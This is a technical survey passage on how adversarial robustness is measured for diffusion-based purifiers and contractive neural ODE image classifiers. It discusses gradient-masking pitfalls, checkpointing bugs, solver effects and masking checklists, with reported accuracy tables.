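AutoAttack probably does badly here because it stops at the first misclassification, and a random purifier may give the correct class on the next run. PGD keeps raising the average loss after the first error, which makes later errors more likely. Lee and Kim found an even larger gap for ADP, an earlier purifier with a similar denoising process, where robust accuracy was 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD.

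Randomness also makes each gradient noisy. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, but every extra run requires another pass through the purifier. An attack on a 100-step purifier with 200 iterations and 20 runs per iteration needs 400,000 denoising steps for one image, plus back-propagation, so evaluators may be tempted to stop the attack early.

Stopping an attack early can inflate measured robustness even when the gradient is exact. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that protect AI agents reading web-shop pages, and back-propagates exactly through every denoising call. Continuing the attack to 180 iterations and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points. The test covered only 20 pages, so the interval for that drop runs from 2.5 to 30 points, but the shorter attack had clearly stopped too soon.

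BPDA is a further source of error. Its usual form for purifiers treats the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged, so the attacker simply passes the classifier's gradient back to the input. Lee and Kim compared this with direct gradients on several defences:

| Defence | BPDA | Direct or surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
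| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

GDMP is a diffusion purifier that also pulls the image towards the original input at each denoising step. DISCO does not use a diffusion model, yet its measured robustness disappeared. The overestimates in this table come from the approximate backward pass, not the adjoint method.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that BPDA suits diffusion purifiers poorly because they change even clean images considerably, and BPDA ignores much of what they do. Blurring and JPEG compression leave most of an image as it was, so treating them as doing nothing gives a usable gradient. Some evaluators still use BPDA because back-propagation through the SDE is computationally demanding. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses it with averaging for this reason, so its robustness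 figures could be much too high.

### Exact gradients through every step

Gradient checkpointing removes the memory problem without changing the gradient. In the simplest version, the attacker runs the purifier and stores only the image after each step, which takes about 1.2 megabytes for 100 steps on CIFAR-10. The attacker then goes back through the steps one at a time, recomputes each from its stored starting image, back-propagates through it and discards the intermediate results. This adds roughly one forward pass of computation.

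Checkpointing therefore returns the gradient of the steps the solver took, provided that the recomputed steps match the original ones.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, combined checkpointing with 200 PGD iterations and 20 random runs per iteration. They compared the result with earlier evaluations of DiffPure at 8/255:

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
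| AutoAttack, adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Earlier attack with checkpointing | 53.52% |
| PGD, surrogate process | 51.13% |
| PGD, checkpointing, 200 iterations, 20 runs | 45.83% |
| The same with 40 runs | 45.64% |
| The same with 400 iterations | 46.16% |

The adjoint and surrogate figures are slightly higher than those given above, probably because they are for a larger classifier. Li and colleagues conclude that the surrogate attack and the early checkpointing attack were both insufficient. The surrogate attack fell short by only about 5 points, compared with 25 for the adjoint attack, so a slightly wrong gradient from a shorter process was far more useful than the adjoint gradient.

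The early checkpointing attack shows that the full gradient is not enough to make an attack strong. It used a gradient that was in principle better than the surrogate attack's, but it left a higher robust accuracy, so some other part of the attack must have been weaker. Li and colleagues' own attack seems to have converged, since doubling the runs or the iterations changed the result by less than its standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A different kind of attack could still be stronger.

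#### Errors in the checkpointing code

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier attacks and found that several supposedly exact gradients were wrong. One fault comes from the solver library, torchsde, which converts the starting time to its own number format. This format rounds differently from ordinary Python numbers. If the checkpointing code doesn't account for this, it recomputes each step at a slightly different time from the original, and the differences build up.

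On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting gradient differed from the correct one by more than 90% of the correct gradient's length at t* = 0.03, and by 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1. Kassis and colleagues infer that the two gradients were nearly perpendicular, but a 100% difference does not establish this, because a gradient of zero would give the same figure. In either case, an attacker could not rely on the gradient, though the purifier itself had not changed.

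They also found a fault in the published code of *DiffHammer*, an attack designed for purifiers. The code ran the forward process with short steps but applied the gradient of longer steps to the stored images. Lee and Kim's surrogate avoids this mismatch because it uses the long steps in both directions.

Guided purifiers add another path for the gradient. In GDMP, the original image affects every denoising step, so the attacker has to include that influence at each step. The guidance is itself a gradient, and software does not normally keep the information needed to differentiate it again. MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had reported 92.67% robust accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and allowed 128 purification runs per image, robust accuracy fell to 2.73% if one misclassified run counted as a successful attack,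 and to 25.78% if a majority of runs had to be misclassified.

When the final image was purified once, their exact gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%, using 10 attack iterations and 128 runs per gradient. Like the surrogate and checkpointing attacks above, this attack avoids the adjoint method and leaves robust accuracy slightly below 50%, so the original 70.64% is likely an overestimate.

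Kassis and colleagues also argue against the theory behind purification, which assumes that the denoising network turns any input into a natural image. The network makes errors, and an attack with good gradients can exploit them to produce purified images that the classifier gets wrong. Kassis and colleagues describe this as changing the network's parameters, but the trained weights stay fixed, and only the input and the network's response to it change.

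### Repeated attempts and the lowest reported figures

A classifier behind a random purifier can label the same image correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing with a single run understates the risk if an attacker can submit an image several times. They also argue that averaging gradients over all runs can mislead an attack, and their own attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool.

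Kassis and colleagues repeated these attacks with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each attack ran for up to 100 iterations and averaged gradients over ten runs. They measured success in two ways, first counting an attack as successful if any of the ten runs misclassified the image, and then only if a majority did.

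| Attack | DiffPure, any wrong | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any wrong | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| AutoAttack, exact gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| *DiffAttack* method, exact gradient | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| *DiffHammer* method, exact gradient | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The lowest figures at 8/255 are therefore 10.16% for DiffPure and 3.91% for GDMP. The *DiffAttack* (2023) method, which adds losses at intermediate denoising steps, and the *DiffHammer* method gave no consistent advantage once every attack had correct gradients. Under majority voting, the *DiffHammer* method led by three images on DiffPure and did clearly worse than the standard attack on GDMP. This weakens the claim that averaging over runs is a serious obstacle.

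The "any wrong" figures measure something different from the earlier 46%. The attack checked ten runs at every iteration, so it had up to 1,000 chances per image to find an error. Even an unaltered image that the system misclassifies on average once in 1,000 runs would have about a 63% chance of being misclassified at least once in that many runs. Kassis and colleagues report clean accuracies of 89.06% and 91.80% for these purifiers, but measured them with a single run. Repeating the test without a perturbation would show how many of the errors come from chance alone.

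The majority columns are less affected by lucky errors, but they describe a different defence because voting changes the deployed function. When the vote and the gradient each used 128 runs instead of ten, robust accuracy under the standard attack rose to 47.72% for DiffPure and 32.81% for GDMP. Averaging over more runs also gave the attacker a better gradient, so the increase probably reflects a real benefit of voting.

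Against DiffPure with a ten-run vote, robust accuracy was 43.75% under the surrogate-process attack and 39.45% under the exact-gradient attack. This difference of 11 images out of 256 is much smaller than the gap between the adjoint and surrogate methods.

#### Attacks with a different limit

Kassis and colleagues measured still lower accuracy with an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. It limits the visible difference, as estimated by a neural network, instead of the change to each pixel. Under majority voting over 128 runs, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 2.73% and 3.13% for DiffPure with two different classifiers, and to 0.00% and 0.39% for GDMP. This attack can change a pixel by more than 8/255, so these results do not show how much too high the earlier 8/255 figures were.

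*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a DiffPure variant under the same type of attack, but 90.10% for its own purifier. It also reports that its purifier remained robust to attack images transferred from the DiffPure variant. The purifier runs an optimisation for each image, like some of the defences whose robustness Croce and colleagues found overestimated. Accepting the 90% would first require an independent attack through the full optimisation.

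Evaluation practice has partly improved. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaging instead of AutoAttack, and Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran both in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*. For the gradient, Lee and Kim recommend direct back-propagation where memory allows and the surrogate process otherwise. With checkpointing, memory is now rarely a reason to choose the surrogate, but the surrogate's shorter running time still is.

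### Where adjoint gradients worked

DiffPure also has a nearly deterministic version, which adds random noise only at the start and then follows an ordinary differential equation back to a clean image. Nie and colleagues found this version much less robust under AutoAttack and attributed the difference to its lack of randomness. Li and colleagues later compared similar processes with 100 steps each, using PGD and exact gradients.

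| Denoising process | AutoAttack, original evaluation | PGD, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 39.86% | 41.21% |
| Random | 70.64% | 45.83% |

The advantage of the random process shrank from 31 points to less than 5. The deterministic version's accuracy hardly changed, although Nie and colleagues presumably used adjoint gradients for it as well. This suggests the adjoint method worked reasonably well on the deterministic equation and badly on the random one. The two evaluations differ in their attacks, classifiers and solvers, so the close agreement in the first row could be partly coincidence. AutoAttack's difficulties with randomness also explain some of the drop in the second row.

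The earlier example may explain why. Solving back from t = 0 to t* undoes the contraction of the denoising process, which magnifies any error. In the direction where clean images vary by one brightness level, the exact deterministic equation contracts differences by a factor of about 41, while the random one contracts them by about 1,800. The recovered states and the gradients computed from them are therefore much more sensitive to error in the random case.

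*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of adjoint gradients working. It attacks detectors that decide whether an image is a real photograph or comes from a diffusion model. One detector, DIRE, uses a deterministic equation to turn the image into noise and back, then classifies the difference between the original and the reconstruction. This difference tends to be smaller for generated images than for real ones.

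Jiang and colleagues computed the gradient through DIRE's solver with the adjoint method. They ran a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255, with adaptive step sizes, on test sets of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each of four image generators. Accuracy fell to almost 0% for every generator. The same happened to two other detectors, but those results aren't evidence about the adjoint method, because one detector adds noise in a single step and the other doesn't use a diffusion process.

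It is hard to reduce accuracy to near 0% with a useless gradient. Random guessing would give a two-class detector about 50% accuracy, so the attack must have pushed real images towards "generated" and generated images towards "real". Attack images made for the other two detectors, with different generators as training sources, left DIRE's accuracy at about 50% on average. The direct attack lowered it much further, which suggests that DIRE's adjoint gradient pointed in useful directions.

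DIRE is probably an easier target than DiffPure. DIRE's solver adds no random noise, and its decision depends on small reconstruction errors that a perturbation can easily overwhelm. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their adjoint gradients with exact ones, so the gradients may still have contained errors too small to stop the attack.

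## Contractive neural ODEs: a case where masking was tested for and not found

Some differential equations pull all their solutions towards one another, which shrinks any change an attacker makes to the starting state. A network built on such an equation can therefore be genuinely harder to fool. The solver's steps must shrink differences too, and whether they do depends on their length. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) describes training such networks and reports a test for gradient masking. Direct attacks worked much better than transferred ones, which is the opposite of what masking would produce.

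### When a solver's steps preserve contraction

A flow is contractive with rate c > 0 if any two solutions u and v satisfy

‖u(t) − v(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ct) · ‖u(0) − v(0)‖

This holds if, for all states u and v,

⟨f(u) − f(v), u − v⟩ ≤ −c · ‖u − v‖²

which is the earlier condition on μ with μ = −c. It asks for more than the negative eigenvalues that SODEF's training aims for. Take dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −y. Both eigenvalues are −1, but a difference of 1 in y grows to a difference of length 3.7 by time 1, and only then starts to decay. A network that stops at time 1 would pass on the enlarged difference.

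Suppose f also has Lipschitz constant L. One Euler step of length h turns u into u + h · f(u), so the squared distance between two states becomes

‖u − v‖² + 2h · ⟨f(u) − f(v), u − v⟩ + h² · ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 − 2hc + h²L²) · ‖u − v‖²

The factor is below 1 if h < 2c/L². Rotation makes this limit on h smaller. If the state shrinks at rate 1 while rotating at speed 3, then L² is 10 and h has to stay below 0.2. The table shows how a difference of length 1 changes over a time of 1. The last column uses implicit Euler, a different method explained below.

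| Step length | Euler | Implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Exact solution | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In this example, the step length changes the model. With one Euler step, the deployed function triples the difference between any two inputs, although the exact solution of its equation shrinks that difference to about a third. An attacker who back-propagates through the solver's steps gets the correct gradient in every row, so none of these changes in sensitivity is a measurement error.

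The condition h < 2c/L² is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if f is the negative gradient of a convex function, Euler steps never increase distances as long as h ≤ 2/L. The inner product in the formula above is then at most −‖f(u) − f(v)‖²/L, which cancels the last term. For example, the layer x − h · Aᵀσ(Ax + b), where the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, never increases distances for h up to 2/‖A‖². Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (2023) extends this kind of limit to other Runge–Kutta methods.

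### Implicit Euler skip connections

Implicit Euler evaluates f at the end of the step:

u₁ = u + h · f(u₁)

The unknown u₁ appears on both sides, so each step requires solving an equation. In return, a contractive equation stays contractive at any step length. Subtracting the equations for two solutions and taking the inner product with u₁ − v₁ gives

‖u₁ − v₁‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ / (1 + hc)

Implicit Euler can contract even when the equation does not. The exact solution of dx/dt = 3x grows by a factor of about 20 over a time of 1, but a single implicit Euler step over the same time solves x₁ = x₀ + 3x₁, which gives x₁ = −0.5x₀. The coarse solver makes the deployed layer much less sensitive to its input than the exact solution is.

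Li, He and Lin (2020), in *Implicit Euler Skip Connections*, tried to bring this stability to residual networks. Their block starts from the output of an ordinary residual block, x + f(x), and improves it by gradient descent on

r(z) = ‖z − x − f(z)‖²

which is zero at the implicit solution for a step of length 1. Most of their networks take only one descent step, of size 0.05 or 0.1.

One descent step does not reproduce implicit Euler. For f(x) = −1.5x, explicit Euler gives −0.5x and implicit Euler gives 0.4x. A descent step of size 0.05 moves the explicit result to about 0.06x, which is closer to the implicit one. For f(x) = −4x, a descent step of the same size moves the explicit result from −3x to 5x, although the implicit solution is 0.2x. So implicit Euler's guarantee for arbitrary step lengths does not extend to the networks.

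*Supplementary Materials for Implicit Euler Skip Connections* (2020) proves that an exact implicit block is at least as likely to be stable as an ordinary block, assuming the slopes of f have the same distribution in both networks. A block is stable if it does not enlarge small differences. When x is a single number and f has slope a, an ordinary block is stable if a lies between −2 and 0, and an exact implicit block is stable if a is at most 0 or at least 2. The paper proves in general that the first condition implies the second. However, training could make the slope distributions differ, and the argument covers only very small perturbations.

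The measured gains on CIFAR-10 were small but consistent. All the networks below were adversarially trained, and the PGD attacks used a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Attack | Ordinary blocks | Implicit Euler blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 39.89% | 40.91% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | 44.07% | 45.31% |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | PGD, 20 steps | 55.50% | 58.06% |
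| WideResNet-34, TRADES | PGD, 100 steps | 53.95% | 57.01% |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | Carlini–Wagner | 61.62% | 66.25% |

Li and colleagues also checked whether extra computation alone could explain the gain. They made a ResNet-34 deeper by applying blocks twice with the same weights, which raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.09 points, compared with 1.16 points for the implicit version.

Li and colleagues did not run a gradient-free attack. Their only transfer test used FGSM at 16/255, so its results cannot be compared with those of the direct attacks at 8/255. The descent step could also introduce error, because an attacker has to differentiate through a calculation that already contains a gradient. Guided purifiers such as GDMP posed the same difficulty. Li and colleagues do not address this when they describe their attacks. The gains are about one to five points, so even a small error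 of this kind would matter.

Implicit methods have remained uncommon, partly because they require more computation. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* also considers implicit Euler, but reports prohibitive training times and uncompetitive early results. *IM-BERT* (2025) later applied implicit Euler to a language model.

### Finding the contraction rate from eigenvalues

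To train a contractive network, one needs to know whether f contracts. Guglielmi and colleagues calculate this for f(u) = σ(Au + b), where the slope of σ lies between m and 1. For any two states,

f(u) − f(v) = D · A · (u − v)

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries between m and 1. The worst value of μ is therefore the largest eigenvalue of (DA + AᵀDᵀ)/2 over all such D.

Their algorithm searches for the worst D by following the gradient of this eigenvalue. An outer loop then finds the smallest m for which the equation still contracts. If the network's activation function has a slope below m anywhere, they subtract a small multiple of the identity matrix from A until the condition holds. They repeat the check after every training step. De Marinis and Guglielmi (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, replace this uniform shift with the smallest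 change to the weights that achieves a chosen stability bound.

On MNIST, the shift lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, to 96.84% from 97.07% for a plain neural ODE. Under FGSM at ε = 0.06, accuracy was 57.69% with the shift, 34.30% for the plain network, and 38.93% for SODEF. FGSM was the only attack, so these figures are loose upper estimates of robust accuracy.

Guglielmi and colleagues also varied the Euler step of the contractive network:

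| Step length | Clean images | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.99% | 88.26% | 58.80% |
| 0.05 | 96.84% | 87.43% | 57.69% |
| 0.1 | 96.89% | 88.68% | 62.61% |
| 0.2 | 96.56% | 88.07% | 63.18% |
| 0.33 | 94.72% | 86.41% | 63.54% |

At the larger limit, the longest steps gave the highest accuracy under attack, even though Guglielmi and colleagues remark that contraction seems to weaken at a step of about 0.33. The longer steps may have made the deployed function more robust. But the networks were trained with the adjoint method, and if FGSM used adjoint gradients too, longer steps would also have made the attack's gradients less accurate. Repeating FGSM with direct back-propagation would distinguish between the two explanations.

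*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) reports the opposite trend for another contractive-style design, with both clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 falling steadily as the solver became less accurate. This suggests that a coarse solver does not always raise measured robustness.

### The transfer test on contractive networks

Zakwan and colleagues use a penalty on the weights to encourage contraction, but don't enforce it. Their network has one convolutional layer, a neural ODE and a linear classifier. The ODE is dx/dt = σ(Wx + b), where W is a convolution and the slope of σ lies between 0.1 and 1. It runs from time 0 to 0.1 in ten Euler steps of 0.01.

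They derive the penalty from the condition that, for every state,

−ρI − (J + Jᵀ) is positive definite

where J is the Jacobian of f. They describe ρ as the contraction rate, but the condition as printed guarantees only half of it. A small difference d between two states satisfies d‖d‖²/dt = dᵀ(J + Jᵀ)d ≤ −ρ‖d‖², so its length shrinks like e^(−ρt/2). With their setting of ρ = 2, the guaranteed reduction over a time of 0.1 is about 10%.

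Checking eigenvalues for a large convolution would be slow, so Zakwan and colleagues use a row condition like SODEF's, comparing each diagonal entry with the rest of its row. In a convolution, the diagonal entries are the centre weights of the filters that map a channel to itself. With the settings above, each of these weights must be below −10 − 5S, where S is the sum of the absolute values of the other weights leading into and out of the channel. The penalty grows with the size of the violation. They do not report whether the trained filters met the condition.

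If S were zero and the centre weight were −10, the ODE would shrink differences by between 10% and 63%, depending on the slope of σ. L would be 10, so the general condition would allow Euler steps of up to 0.02, which is longer than the paper's step of 0.01. If other weights were larger, that condition would require shorter steps.

The experiment used two datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. For each dataset, ten networks were trained with the penalty and ten without. Accuracy on unaltered images was 98% on MNIST and 88% on FashionMNIST, with or without the penalty. The table shows mean accuracy on altered images.

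| Change to the image | MNIST, plain | MNIST, penalty | FashionMNIST, plain | FashionMNIST, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 45% | 79% | 47% | 72% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 91% | 95% | 62% | 71% |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 63% | 86% | 29% | 47% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 36% | 66% | 11% | 26% |

The gain under random noise is useful evidence because it does not depend on gradients. However, the robustness is modest. The largest perturbation limit is a tenth of the 0.3 that many MNIST studies use, and the plain networks were unusually fragile.

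It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from contraction. Zakwan and colleagues varied ρ from 0.1 to 15, which raises the guaranteed reduction from about 0.5% to 53%, but accuracy under noise and FGSM hardly changed. Perhaps the penalty helps mainly by keeping most filter weights small, which would make the network less sensitive whatever the exact contraction rate.

#### Direct and transferred attacks

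To test for masking, they made adversarial MNIST images on networks without the penalty and tried them on networks with the same architecture and the penalty added.

| Attack on the contractive networks | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, direct | 94.8% | 84.9% | 68.0% |
| FGSM, transferred | 96.9% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| PGD, direct | 94.7% | 84.0% | 64.9% |
| PGD, transferred | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.3% |

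If the contractive networks had useless gradients, a direct attack would fail, but adversarial images made on a network with good gradients might still fool them. Kang and colleagues saw this pattern in one version of SODEF. Against the contractive networks, the direct attack was stronger than the transferred images at every perturbation limit, by 24 points at ε = 0.03, so their gradients must contain a lot of useful information.

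Other details are consistent with this. PGD was slightly stronger than FGSM, and accuracy fell steeply as the perturbation limit grew, whereas it stayed nearly flat for Chu and colleagues' networks. Fixed Euler steps rule out jumps from rejected steps, and contraction over such a short time is probably far too weak to make gradients round to zero. Zakwan and colleagues trained by differentiating the discretised network. If they attacked it the same way, their attacks used the gradient of the deployed function.

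The test can't exclude partial masking, though. At ε = 0.03, it would have indicated masking only if accuracy under direct PGD had exceeded 89.3%. If the true robust accuracy were 40%, for example, and faulty gradients had raised the measured value to 64.9%, the test would have given the same result, because the transferred images were too weak to reveal an error of that size.

The transferred attacks were probably weak because they all came from unregularised networks, which may rely on different features of the digits. Another contractive network with a different random start would have been a closer match, and Zakwan and colleagues had ten of these. They also ran no gradient-free attack, did not change the solver, did not report the number of PGD steps, and tested only on MNIST. They conclude that the gradients remain "unobscured and non-vanishing", which is likely, but one transfer test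 cannot establish it. The true robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 is probably somewhat below 64.9%, with no sign that the solver caused the difference.

### Suppressing Lyapunov exponents

Contractivity is a demand on every pair of states. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent instead measures how fast small differences grow around one particular input. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, define the largest exponent at input x as

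λ(T, x) = (1/T) · ln ‖∂y(T)/∂x‖

where y(T) is the state at time T and the norm is the largest factor by which the derivative can stretch a vector. An exponent of 0.5 means that the most sensitive direction grows like e^(0.5t) on average. If a flow contracts with rate c, every exponent is at most −c.

The exponent describes only the effect of very small input changes, so a low value does not guarantee robustness. In the earlier example dy/dt = y − y³, the exponent is about −1.3 at x = 0.1 and T = 10, yet lowering x by 0.11 changes the class. At the class boundary, x = 0, the exponent is +1. Kuehn and Wöhrer likewise observed ridges of high exponents in trained networks that roughly traced the boundary between the classes.

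They trained neural ODEs on the "moons" data, two interleaved crescents of points in a plane, with Euler steps of 0.1 up to T = 10. The new training loss is

ordinary loss + γ · average of max(λ(T₁, x), δ)

With δ = 0.05, the penalty acts only on exponents above 0.05, so it discourages expansion without pushing the network to contract. T₁ sets how much of the integration the penalty covers. The exponents are computed from the product of the Euler steps' Jacobians, so they describe the ODE layer as deployed. Kuehn and Wöhrer report that shorter steps and higher-order solvers did not qualitatively change the dynamics.

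When the penalty covered the whole integration, the class boundary hardly changed. The dynamics spread the points less, but the final linear layer compensated by stretching its input more. The penalty had a larger effect when it covered only the early part, up to T₁ = 2 in one network and T₁ = 6 in another. This shorter penalty flattened the ridge of high exponents and widened the band of low confidence between the classes. It also needed less computation, because training had to differentiate through the derivative of only the early steps.

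Kuehn and Wöhrer describe this as improved adversarial robustness, but they ran no attack, reported no robust accuracy and did not test for masking. Their evidence is plots of confidence and exponents. A wider band of low confidence could help to detect attacks, but robust accuracy depends on the position of the decision boundary. If the boundary stays in place, the network is as easy to fool as before. In two dimensions, testing a fine grid of points around each test input would measure robust accuracy almost exactly, without gradients.

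### What a bound on the flow proves for a classifier

A contractive ODE layer does not make the whole classifier contractive. Suppose a linear layer A₁ comes before the ODE and a linear layer A₂ after it. If the ODE layer multiplies differences by at most C, the whole network multiplies them by at most

K = ‖A₂‖ · C · ‖A₁‖

The decision cannot change if the correct class leads by more than √2 · K times the Euclidean length of the input change. Certificates for equilibrium models use the same margin condition. On a 28 × 28 image, a limit of 0.03 per pixel allows a Euclidean change of up to 0.84. If each of the two linear layers can triple a difference and the ODE shrinks it by 10%, then K is 3 × 0.9 × 3 = 8.1 and the required lead is about 9.6. Training can meet the contraction condition and still lose its benefit by enlarging A₂.

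The bound is usually loose because it multiplies the worst case of each layer, and the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes that, without special structure, it is hard to improve on a factor of 1 + L for a residual layer x + f(x), where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. For f(x) = −1.5x, this factor is 2.5, although the layer computes −0.5x and so halves the distance between any two inputs.

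Guglielmi and colleagues' bound is tighter, but it still uses the worst slopes of σ at every moment, so it is sharp only if some solution passes through those slopes throughout. In one of their examples, where the weights change over time, the bound falls from 3.48 to 0.87 when the minimum slope rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

Stronger contraction also limits what the ODE can learn. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) reports that unconstrained neural ODEs trained for classification tend to expand differences, and warns that requiring contraction may considerably reduce accuracy. As a compromise, *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) alternates expanding and contracting layers and balances their durations so that the whole flow does not expand.

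For a proof about the deployed function, C must bound the solver's steps as well as the exact flow. With fixed Euler steps, one can apply the step condition above. An adaptive solver is harder because the proof must cover every sequence of steps the solver might choose for inputs within the perturbation limit. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) restricts these choices with a minimum step length of 0.02 and a limit on repeated rejections. When the solver reaches either restriction, it keeps its current step length and accepts all further steps, even if they miss the tolerance.

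## Checks that separate solver-made masking from real robustness

General checks for gradient masking look for results that should not occur when an attack works properly. They detect many failures, but a solver can also produce a smooth, plausible gradient of the wrong function, and most of these checks do not test for that. Networks that run a solver therefore need further tests that keep the weights fixed and change the solver or the gradient.

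### Five signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients, and warn that the list may not cover every case.

**One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack because it can correct its direction along the way. If FGSM beats PGD, PGD has probably got stuck. But PGD can still be weak even when it beats FGSM. In Chu and colleagues' 2020 tests, PGD beat FGSM at every limit, yet a later PGD attack with smaller steps lowered the score of what was probably the same network by another 34 points.

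**Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** An attack that sees only a model's outputs has less information than one with full access, so it should do worse. This comparison revealed masking in SOBlock, but it can miss masking when the black-box attack is weak. On SODEF under the Euclidean limit, the black-box Square attack did worse than the gradient-based APGD attacks, even though SODEF's robustness score was too high there as well.

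**Attacks without a limit fail.** With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker can turn any image into one of another class, so success should reach 100%. A lower figure means that the attack gets stuck. The adaptive Euler layer described earlier, whose output jumps at x = 1, can pass this check even though its gradient misleads the attack. From x = 0.9, the gradient leads the attack downwards until the class flips just below zero, after a change of about 0.9. The attack never finds the flip just above x = 1, which needs a change of only about 0.1.

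**Random search can find adversarial inputs that gradients miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest testing 100,000 or more random points within the limit. This would reveal the jump in the single-number example, but it is a weak test for images. For a linear score with 3,072 equal weights of size m, moving every pixel value by ε in the right direction changes the score by 3,072εm. Uniform random changes mostly cancel, so the resulting change in score has a standard deviation of only 32εm. The best of 100,000 draws would reach about 140εm, less than 5% of what a gradient attack can achieve.

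**A larger perturbation limit does not raise the attack's success rate.** Accuracy that stays flat as the limit grows, as it did under FGSM on Chu and colleagues' networks, suggests that the attack cannot use the extra room. Falling accuracy is weaker evidence that masking is absent. On their MNIST network, accuracy under PGD fell as the limit grew but was still far above the true value at the largest limit.

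### A longer checklist, and a defence that passed the short one

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a longer checklist, drawn from evaluations that had gone wrong. It includes most of the five signs, along with the following advice.

| Advice | What it detects | How it can pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, end to end | An attack that ignores part of the defence | The gradient may still belong to another function, as with the adjoint method |
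| Use attacks unlike the one used in training | A network that has learned to defeat one attack | Variants of PGD share the same faulty gradient |
| Add a gradient-free attack, and one that sees only the decision | Useless gradients | The attacks have too few queries, or the defence is random |
| Transfer images from a similar model | Useless gradients | The models differ too much, or the images barely cross the class boundary |
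| Double the number of iterations | An attack that stopped too soon | A zero gradient leaves the image unchanged, however long the attack runs |
| Remove parts of the defence and attack again | A component that blocks the attack | Removing a solver also changes the function |
| Try the attack on defences already known to be broken | Faulty attack code | The code works there but not with a new solver |

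Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting results image by image, as AutoAttack does, so that an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Reporting the lowest average accuracy under any single attack gives a higher figure, by more than four points for SODEF. Per-image results also make comparisons between attacks more sensitive, since a gradient-free attack should rarely break an image that a gradient-based attack missed.

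They call their own items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some useless defences would satisfy all of them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found such a case for the shorter list of five signs. They tested Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds random noise inside the network and learns how strong to make it. The paper that proposed PNI had reported none of the five signs.

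Popovic and colleagues trained networks adversarially with and without PNI, then attacked them with ten PGD steps and five restarts. They repeated the attack with EOT, averaging the gradient over 25 random draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S, a transformer. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs at a perturbation limit of 4/255, where PNI uses one noise strength per layer. ResNet-50 was tested on 100 classes and DeiT-S on 1,000.

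| Network | Clean images | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| ResNet-50 with PNI | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 65.04% | 27.24% | not needed |
| DeiT-S with PNI | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

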